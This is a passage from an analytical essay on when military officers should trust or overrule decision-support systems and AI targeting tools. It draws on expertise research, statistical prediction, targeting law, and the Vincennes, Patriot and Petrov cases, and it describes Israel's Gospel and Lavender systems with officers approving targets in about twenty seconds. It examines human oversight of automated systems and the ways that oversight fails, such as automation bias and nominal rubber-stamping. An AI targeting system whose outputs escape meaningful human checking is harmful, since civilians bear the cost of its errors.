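So far, the officer's 80% has been an assumption. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. They found that the commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes this process. The commander recognises a familiar type of situation, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out. The commander takes the action if it seems to work, and modifies it or moves on to the next idea if it has a flaw. Klein (2008) describes similar findings from studies of Navy commanders and leaders of small Army units.

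People often cannot explain such judgements. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them in detail about specific cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. An army could interview experienced image analysts in the same way, but it could hardly do so within a ten-minute deadline.

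Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein mostly studied its successes. They agreed that intuition becomes skilled only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a broad consensus that expertise develops only under specific conditions.

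Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about them. The officer who is sure that the building is a clinic may be right, but that certainty is weak evidence.

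### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 such studies, mostly about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A gap counted as clear if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more.

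Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 29 clinicians in which a researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the same evidence the same way every time. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that scoring predictions by their average success favours formulas almost by definition. Under that scoring, the best prediction for a group of cases that look identical in the data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which is what a good statistical rule estimates.

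*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that letting experts correct a statistical formula did not help in the few settings that researchers had tested by then. In one study, people picked winners of a baseball award, knowing of a rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

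Meehl allowed for an important exception. A formula might give a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast should ignore it. Grove and Meehl accept this exception, but argue that experts make such exceptions too often. When an expert and a formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they score the same, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they do not.

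An officer may still be right to override the system in some cases. Grove and Meehl point out that many conflicts arise because the expert weighs the same facts inconsistently, and that these could hide a smaller number in which the expert knows something decisive. They suggest that experts should override a formula only when the evidence is very strong, though they knew of no study that had tested this. In the even-odds example with independent errors, an officer who always overrides the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, compared with 90 for an officer who never does. An officer who overrides it in only five conflicts, and is right in four of them, is right in 93 cases overall.

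In the cinema example, the broken leg is certain and so is its effect. A call that morning from an aid organisation, confirming that its doctors are treating patients in the building, would be almost as strong a reason to disagree with the system if the system had no record of the call. The way people come and go at the door is a weaker reason, because the system has processed the same video and the officer is only interpreting it differently. That interpretation may still reflect skill, but only the officer's past results could show it. An enemy can also fake such evidence, for example by parking an ambulance outside a headquarters.

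An officer's advantage in information over the machine may not last. Dawes and colleagues mention intensive-care doctors whose judgements beat a formula that lacked what they had seen when examining their patients. A later version of the formula outperformed such judgements. If officers record the facts behind their overrides, engineers can add the useful facts to the system.

Wood and Rebera think this approach misses what people do best. They argue that trained judgement picks up morally important details that no designer could list in advance, such as an enemy soldier who is bathing and poses no immediate threat. The argument is strong when the question is whether to attack a lawful target, which accuracy figures cannot answer. It is weaker when the dispute is over whether a building is a clinic, because an army can check how often the officer's intuitions on such questions prove correct.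 Wood and Rebera also want operators to get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, which again requires them to find out when it was wrong.

### Which military tasks meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as an environment where outcomes are uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. They stress that the same professional may be skilled at one task and poor at another. An earlier review they cite found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The officer in the invented case does some of both jobs. Recognising a truck in a picture is close to photo interpretation, and someone can often confirm the answer. Working out what a building is for requires inferences about people's intentions, and the officer may never find out whether they were right.

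Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would get typhoid, then examined their tongues without washing his hands. He infected them, which made his predictions come true. If an army's damage reports counted every man killed in a strike as a fighter, its officers would get a similar false confirmation.

*Raven Sentry* describes an American AI system that forecast where attacks would occur in Afghanistan. Such forecasts seem easier to check, because an attack either happens at a given place or does not, but a correct warning will look like a false alarm if troops reinforce the place and the attackers stay away. Dawes and colleagues describe the same difficulty on psychiatric wards, where staff take precautions when they expect a patient to become violent.

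Long-range political forecasts are at the other extreme. Kahneman and Klein report that experts have done no better at them than untrained newspaper readers, so a head of government's feeling about a neighbour's plans years ahead deserves little weight. A machine's forecast may deserve no more, since an algorithm needs many similar past cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and fairly stable conditions. Weak human intuition is therefore not enough reason to trust the software. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy when the world changes, as it does when an enemy adapts.

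Exercises could provide some of the missing practice. Roth (2004), in *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making*, observes that military doctrine treats intuition as important but training rarely develops it. Officers could work through old cases with known answers, and their scores would provide the accuracy figure needed for the calculation.

### The figures a commander lacks

A headquarters can agree in advance on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed one. But it needs records of past cases with known answers to estimate how accurate the system and the officer are, what share of objects are hostile, and how often the two make the same errors. Few commanders have such records, and the figures they do have may average over very different conditions. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the American programme's first algorithm was about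 80% accurate in combat trials, a single figure covering people, vehicles and different types of building.

Judging by average accuracy can mean trusting the wrong side in a dispute. Suppose the invented system's 90% comes from tests in which it was right 95% of the time in open desert, where four-fifths of the tests took place, and 70% of the time in towns. When it disagrees with the officer about a building in a town, it is right only 37% of the time, assuming even odds and independent errors. The officer is more likely to be right, even though the system has the better overall record.

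Narrower categories create a different problem, because no army will have enough test cases for every combination of features. Grove and Meehl explain that a person belongs to many groups at once, each with its own death rate, and that ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 combinations. If the system was right in 14 of 20 tests in towns, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put its chance of being right in the dispute between 19% and 59%.

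The commander can still work out how accurate the system would have to be to justify a strike when the officer disagrees. Suppose the officer is right 80% of the time, the officer and the system make errors independently, and a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed one. The system would then need to be more than 94% accurate if command posts and clinics were equally common, and more than 99% accurate if only one building in ten were a command post. If their errors overlap as much as in the earlier example, these thresholds fall to about 90% and 95%. Even the optimistic 85% from the 20 tests is below all four thresholds, so the officer has good reason to refuse the strike without knowing the system's exact accuracy.

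## Whether a commander needs reasons or only a tested record

In the last example, the officer could refuse the strike because of past results alone, without finding out why the software had marked the building. Many critics of military AI would accept that refusal but object if an officer approved a strike on the same basis. They hold that nobody can judge an attack, or answer for it afterwards, without understanding why the system proposed the target. Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job over her company's military work, wrote that if someone asks "Why did you kill that person", having no answer "simply will not do". *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) quotes her and another writer, who wants decision-makers to see a system's data, where the data came from and the logic of the system's algorithms. O'Sullivan was writing about autonomous weapons, but an officer who approves a strike only because of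 a score of 87% has little more of an answer to her question.

Others answer that commanders already depend on things they cannot inspect. Few officers could explain how a radar's software tells aircraft from birds, and no commander can directly observe an intelligence analyst's thinking. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone showed how it works. On this view, testing and a known error rate are enough. The usual phrase is "justified confidence", which roughly means trust based on evidence of how a system performs. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used the phrase in its 2021 final report.

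Kovite adds that the reasons people give for their choices are less dependable than they seem. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but none of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly gave them the other picture. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made. Kovite hopes for AI that explains itself better than people can, and does not conclude that testing is enough.

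One of her examples suggests that a spoken reason can be useful even if it didn't actually cause the decision. In 2015 American forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, instead of a similarly shaped building held by the Taliban. Before the attack, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. A careful listener could have noticed that this reply assumed what the crew member had questioned, whereas a score alone would have given no reasoning to object to.

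The comparisons with radar and aspirin are also weaker than they look. Engineers understand the physics of radar well enough to predict what will jam it. Aspirin is given to patients much like those in the trials, and headaches do not become resistant to it. Antibiotics are a closer match for war, because bacteria evolve resistance and doctors have to keep checking which drugs still work.

### A good record in a new city

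Suppose the invented system labelled 540 of 600 test buildings correctly. For buildings like those in the tests, its true accuracy is probably between 87% and 92%. The army then moves to a city where the telephone network has collapsed and aid agencies have put radio masts on their clinics. In the earlier example the system reacted strongly to a mast combined with radio traffic, so it will now label many clinics as command posts. The 600 results don't reveal this problem, and another 600 tests in the old theatre would only make the accuracy estimate for that theatre more precise. An officer who knew what the system reacts to could predict the problem on the first day.

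Supporters of testing can reply that the army should test again in the new city. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) similarly requires senior officials to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For decision-support systems, CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) recommends teams at the regional commands to help with data and evaluation. But new tests need buildings whose real use someone has confirmed, and a small sample would leave the system's accuracy very uncertain, as it did with the 20 tests in towns.

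Reasons can help even when nothing has changed since the system was tested. Suppose it assigns 100 labels, of which 90 are right. For 85 of them, the score rests on several sources, and 83 are right. For the other 15, it rests on a single old map entry, and only 7 are right. Overall accuracy is 90%, but it is 98% in the first group and 47% in the second, so an officer who learns that today's score depends on the map knows what to check. This is arguably just a more detailed record, since someone had to count how often the map was wrong, but no one could have sorted the cases without knowing what each score rested on. The explanation also helps only if it reflects the actual basis for the score, which the written reasoning of language models often does not.

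A good record is probably enough for a task that repeats under stable conditions, such as recognising a known type of tank in open desert. The record is much less informative when the enemy or the theatre is new.

### Pfaff's argument from fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts tested reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles. People can check the software's identifications, at least in principle, and engineers can retrain a faulty model. Pfaff thinks the standard fails for plans, forecasts and estimates of what an enemy intends, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct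 solution.

Pfaff also draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its wary users catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A better version makes only 5 errors, but its users have relaxed and catch just 1, so 4 get through. The new version would be an improvement if users caught more than 3 of its 5 errors, but tests of the software alone would not reveal the problem because they don't measure how many errors users catch.

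Pfaff therefore wants armies to judge whether people, software and procedures together fit the task and its surroundings. He proposes three tests:

- **Representational fit:** whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without overloading its users.
- **Inferential fit:** whether the people and the software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and can guide action, instead of relying on spurious correlations.
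- **Adaptive fit:** whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback makes the system revise its view.

Staff would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle and check for drift. If a model predicts that the enemy will hold a bridge and scouts then see trucks leaving, it matters how quickly the staff and the software revise that prediction. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) likewise argues that trust depends on military organisation as well as the technology's performance, and that future commanders must understand their systems well enough to challenge them.

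This is a better account of planning than an accuracy score, but the tests are loose. Pfaff gives no threshold for acceptable fit, and plausibility is a poor guide when language models can write a convincing case for a bad plan. The third test depends on feedback, which is often scarce in war. His distinction between present and future also seems misplaced. Nobody can verify tomorrow's weather forecast today either, yet forecasters build up good records. Estimates of enemy intent are hard to score because there are few similar cases. Repeated forecasts of local attacks may therefore be closer to a puzzle than Pfaff's division suggests.

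Pfaff compares trust in a black-box system to a predator's trust in its senses, which need to be right only often enough for it to catch the prey it needs to survive. That standard suits a plan whose failure would lose only a day, but not a strike on a clinic, where being right most of the time cannot make up for a mistake.

### What the law of targeting requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on attacks to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must also cancel or suspend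 an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, but customary law binds them to similar duties.

The commander's duty is to verify the target, which does not require the software to explain its output. Whether the commander has met that duty depends heavily on what else they could have checked. An officer with ten minutes and a drone overhead could make another pass over the building. If they skipped it and relied on an unexplained score of 87%, they would struggle to show that they had done everything feasible. A crew with seconds to decide about an approaching aircraft can do far less, and may be able to act lawfully on a warning that nobody can explain. A good test record is evidence in both cases, but an average over hundreds of buildings does not verify the particular building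 being targeted.

Proportionality is harder to judge without reasons. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so the outcome of a strike does not by itself determine whether it was lawful. The commander has to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and the label "command post, 87%" gives no estimate of either. Someone has to know what the command post controls and how much its loss would hurt the enemy. Judging proportionality therefore does require reasons for the attack, but analysts can supply them even if nobody can explain the system's score.

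A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to approve a target that a coalition partner's system has rated at 0.94. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes five questions for the officer, including where the data came from and whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". Thirty seconds is only enough time to find out whether someone has already checked the answers.

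Israel's military bases its legal defence on a similar separation between software and human verification. It says legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review proposed targets, and only a commander can decide to use force. It describes Lavender, a system it has used in Gaza, as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources but does not replace them. Critics rely largely on reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and described targets being approved after about twenty seconds. The military called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

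The system's opacity causes fairly little legal difficulty if analysts check each proposed target against separate evidence, but their approval verifies almost nothing if they only spend twenty seconds looking at the system's own output. The Cove's article points out that even as the military describes it, the procedure lacks the documentation to withstand an independent review. After a suspected violation, investigators may also be unable to reconstruct why an opaque system proposed the target.

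Commanders can learn a good deal about a system even when nobody can explain its individual scores. They can know which data it uses, broadly how it weighs them and where it tends to fail, and simulations can teach them to recognise odd behaviour. An officer with that knowledge might have foreseen the trouble with masts on clinics.

### Official rules on human judgement

The American directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those people might be engineers, so the officer who approves a strike may never hear the explanation. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand and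 training certified by the armed services. Training must also teach operators and commanders what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions.

These rules apply only to weapons. They cover a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator, but probably not a planning tool on a headquarters computer. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Pentagon official described the policy more broadly, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive allows autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without further input from an operator. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI.

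On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It does not mention explanations, so its position is closer to that of people who would rely on testing.

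Other governments use similarly broad terms. The Cove's article cites "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. It reports that Australia has not yet published an operational standard for strikes that an AI recommends. At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". The United States and its allies have proposed measures there to reduce automation bias among operators. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative from 2023, is more useful for decision-support systems because it covers military AI generally. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias.

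Some in Washington want binding rules for software that gives advice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon. A House draft of the annual defence bill would go further by covering AI that recommends targets or plans, even when a person makes the decision. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026), one defence analyst called that a "big change". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use those records after a strike, but keeping them would not ensure that the officer sees the logic before approving one.

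## Past cases in which crews followed or overruled a machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Several of the crew remembered seeing the aircraft descend towards them on their screens, but the ship's data tapes showed that it had climbed the whole way. Writers on automation often cite the case alongside two others. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft over Iraq, and in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack. None of these systems used machine learning. Engineers had written their rules, but the people using them still had only minutes to decide whether to trust what their screens showed.

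### USS Vincennes, 1988

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the main source on what the crew could see. According to the ship's data tapes, Aegis picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away and tracked it climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. The aircraft stayed inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, a radio that answers identification signals with a code, replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

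Kahn and colleagues are right that Aegis showed the aircraft ascending, but wrong that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. The climb and the Mode III code fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III at times and sometimes followed commercial routes. The crew therefore had no identification from Aegis to overrule. They misread or never looked at data that suggested, correctly, that the aircraft was civilian.

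The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter came largely from another display, which briefly showed a military (Mode II) code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but this display did not follow a moving target automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it went on collecting replies from around the airfield. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis system never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but an operator labelled the track "F-14" on a large shared screen, and most of the team accepted the label.

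The crew could have checked the altitude in a second or two. The large screens the captain was watching could not show it, but smaller read-outs at individual consoles did. Shortly before the captain fired, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence had a read-out in front of him, but passed the reports on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Another officer had suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged the remark, but nobody pursued it.

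The captain decided to fire just over seven minutes after the first radar contact, and he had known about the aircraft for only roughly the last four. He was also directing the gun battle, and one of his two guns had jammed. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was not monitoring the distress frequency. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. An officer on USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat to the *Sides*.

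Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the crew to fit new information to a story they already believed, a process the specialists called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had some grounds for expecting an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two were airliners, but that count covered only aircraft that ships had found suspicious enough to challenge. The schedule for Bandar Abbas listed ten civilian flights that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. Those figures alone gave the crew good reason to think that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas might be an airliner.

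The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that a captain relying only on the Aegis data might not have fired. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correcting either mistake would have changed the decision, because crews had standing orders to assume that any unidentified track from Iran was an enemy, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe is more convincing about the F-14 label than about the altitude, because Fogarty's report called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

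### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot crews' mistake was closer to the opposite. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. Automatic mode came from an earlier system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley argued against using it for ordinary air defence, where the sky is crowded and the evidence is often ambiguous.

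On 22 March 2003, an air-defence battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's system, which its operators had been told to trust, had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the operators thought that they were under attack. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that they had followed their rules for self-defence. Two of the best ways to check the classification were unavailable. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, although it seemed to the jet's crew to be working, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The battery was also operating "autonomously", which here means separately from its headquarters rather than without people, so the operators could not easily ask anyone else what the object was.

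After that, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire automatically. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead, killing its pilot. The officer had not knowingly accepted or rejected the system's classification.

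Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, this can only be true of the Tornado. Requiring human approval would probably not have saved the Tornado if someone had already approved the shot, but it might have saved the F/A-18.

Later reviews found that the problems had started long before the war. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), named after the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, reports that the system had misclassified aircraft in earlier tests. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training never included warnings about it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". An Army board criticised the training for relying on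 rote drills, and thought the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

The UK Ministry of Defence also attributed the loss of the Tornado partly to the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement and the battery's separate operation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cited the identification equipment used by American and allied forces, which had already performed poorly in exercises. It also found that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which did not occur. During 30 days of fighting, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles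 while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause a disaster. The board recommended giving operators more control.

The U.S. Army (2004) said that it had since improved the hardware, software and tactics. Hawley confirms that crews now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications, but says the Army has not made their training much longer. That may limit the benefit of giving crews more control. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone has to press the button.

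Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to make decisions themselves and to expect some of their equipment to fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy can prevent every accident. In their view, the *Vincennes* crew trusted the machine too little. With the stray code, however, the crew also trusted one display too much.

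### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors. He could not order a counterattack himself. After about five minutes, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The United States had launched no missiles, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds.

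Petrov had as much reason to expect an attack as the crew of the *Vincennes* did five years later. Relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before. In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so a warning of five made little sense. The satellite system was new, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Ground radars had not confirmed any missiles. He also spoke of a gut feeling, and said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even.

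Only one of these reasons came from knowledge of the system. Petrov knew that the satellites and their software were immature, so a high reliability rating meant less to him than it might have to someone who had seen only the rating. His expectation about the number of missiles came from knowledge of the enemy, which the satellites did not take into account. This reason was sensible but not conclusive, since an attacker might have fired a few missiles first to destroy Soviet command posts. The radars were a separate check, but a weak one at that stage, because they could not detect missiles still below the horizon.

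Petrov's gut feeling may have combined these reasons or come from experience with the equipment. It could hardly have been a trained sense of what a real attack looked like, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include repeated practice with clear feedback, and nobody had ever practised recognising a real nuclear attack. He could have learned how the system behaved when it went wrong, but no public evidence shows how often he had seen it do so. His decision therefore rested mostly on reasons he could put into words, and he used intuition to settle what they left open.

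Even so, Petrov had a strong reason for caution, because reporting an attack that was not happening might have helped to start a nuclear war. Real attacks were so rare that most warnings from even a good system could be false, as in the earlier calculation about rare targets. But dismissing a real attack could have cost Soviet leaders minutes they needed to respond. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the warning, so the common claim that he alone saved the world goes beyond the evidence.

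### Why these outcomes do not give a rule

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people did | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | A climbing aircraft with a code any aircraft could use, and briefly a military code on another display | Fired | An airliner |
| Patriot and the Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | Fired | A British jet |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | Readied the launchers, which then fired | An American jet |
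| Petrov | Five missile launches | Reported a false alarm | No launches |

In a loose sense, Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew both overruled a machine, but he was right and they were disastrously wrong. Always trusting the machine might have saved Flight 655, but Petrov would then have reported a nuclear attack. The Tornado might have been saved if Patriot crews had followed a rule of distrusting their system, but that rule could also have let through the nine real missiles that Patriot batteries engaged in the same war.

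Comparing the sources of the conflicting evidence is more useful. Petrov's doubts rested partly on information from outside the satellite system. On the *Vincennes*, the reports that the aircraft was descending had no source other than the operators' consoles, which showed it climbing. Three other people supported the claim, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. An officer who disagrees with a system because of new information has a much better reason than one who has misremembered its display. This distinction seems sound, but three famous cases cannot show how often it would lead to the right decision.

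Outcomes can also make a decision look better or worse than it was. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's reasoning might now be a standard example of human complacency. After the F/A-18 incident, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crew had acted as it was trained to. Decisions should be judged by what each person knew and could have checked at the time. By that standard, the adviser on the *Vincennes* did worse than the officer in the Patriot battalion, because the correct altitude was on the console in front of him.

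### The cases that nobody remembers

People remember these cases because of how they ended, so the cases are poor evidence of how often crews are right to overrule a machine. Suppose that crews overrule a warning system 200 times and are right in 120 of those cases. Most of the decisions, right or wrong, have no visible consequences. If three of the mistakes kill people and one of the correct decisions becomes famous, a historian will find four cases. Overruling the system will seem wrong three times out of four, although it was right 60% of the time.

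The same bias affects cases in which people follow a machine. Of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in 2003, two hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so those two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The first rate measures how reliable a decision to fire was, while the second measures how dangerous the batteries were to passing aircraft. Neither measures how often operators correctly dismissed a false track, because those decisions did not lead to an engagement.

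Near misses can also disappear from the record. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the *Vincennes* incident, USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The airliner turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. The event appears in the investigation because Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested, and it might otherwise have left only an entry in a radio log.

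The evidence also differs in quality. For the *Vincennes*, investigators could compare what people remembered with what Aegis had recorded every second. One air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but investigators concluded that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Petrov's reasons are known mainly from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. He may have remembered them accurately, but the *Vincennes* recordings are a good reason not to assume so.

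## AI targeting systems in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Public evidence about the AI systems that the Israeli and American militaries now use to find targets comes mostly from unnamed soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists, plus a UN inquiry, death counts and the two militaries' own statements. Nobody outside those militaries has records comparable to the *Vincennes* tapes. The sources on Gaza and Iran describe people accepting recommendations quickly, but disagree about why. For Somalia, there are casualty figures from before and after an AI system arrived, but almost no evidence of how anyone used it.

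### Gospel and Lavender

When Israel's war with the Palestinian armed group Hamas began in October 2023, the Israeli military first bombed targets that analysts had listed over many years. The list soon ran low, so the military turned to Gospel, software that searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other targets. The Washington Post described the system in the war's fourteenth month, after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with it. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day.

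A related program, Lavender, scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing address often can raise the score. Once the bombing had driven families from their homes, frequent moves were a much weaker sign of membership, so engineers would have had to adjust for that. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

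The best-known account of how officers used Lavender comes from six of them, who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. One Israeli intelligence source, quoted by Airwars, described spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

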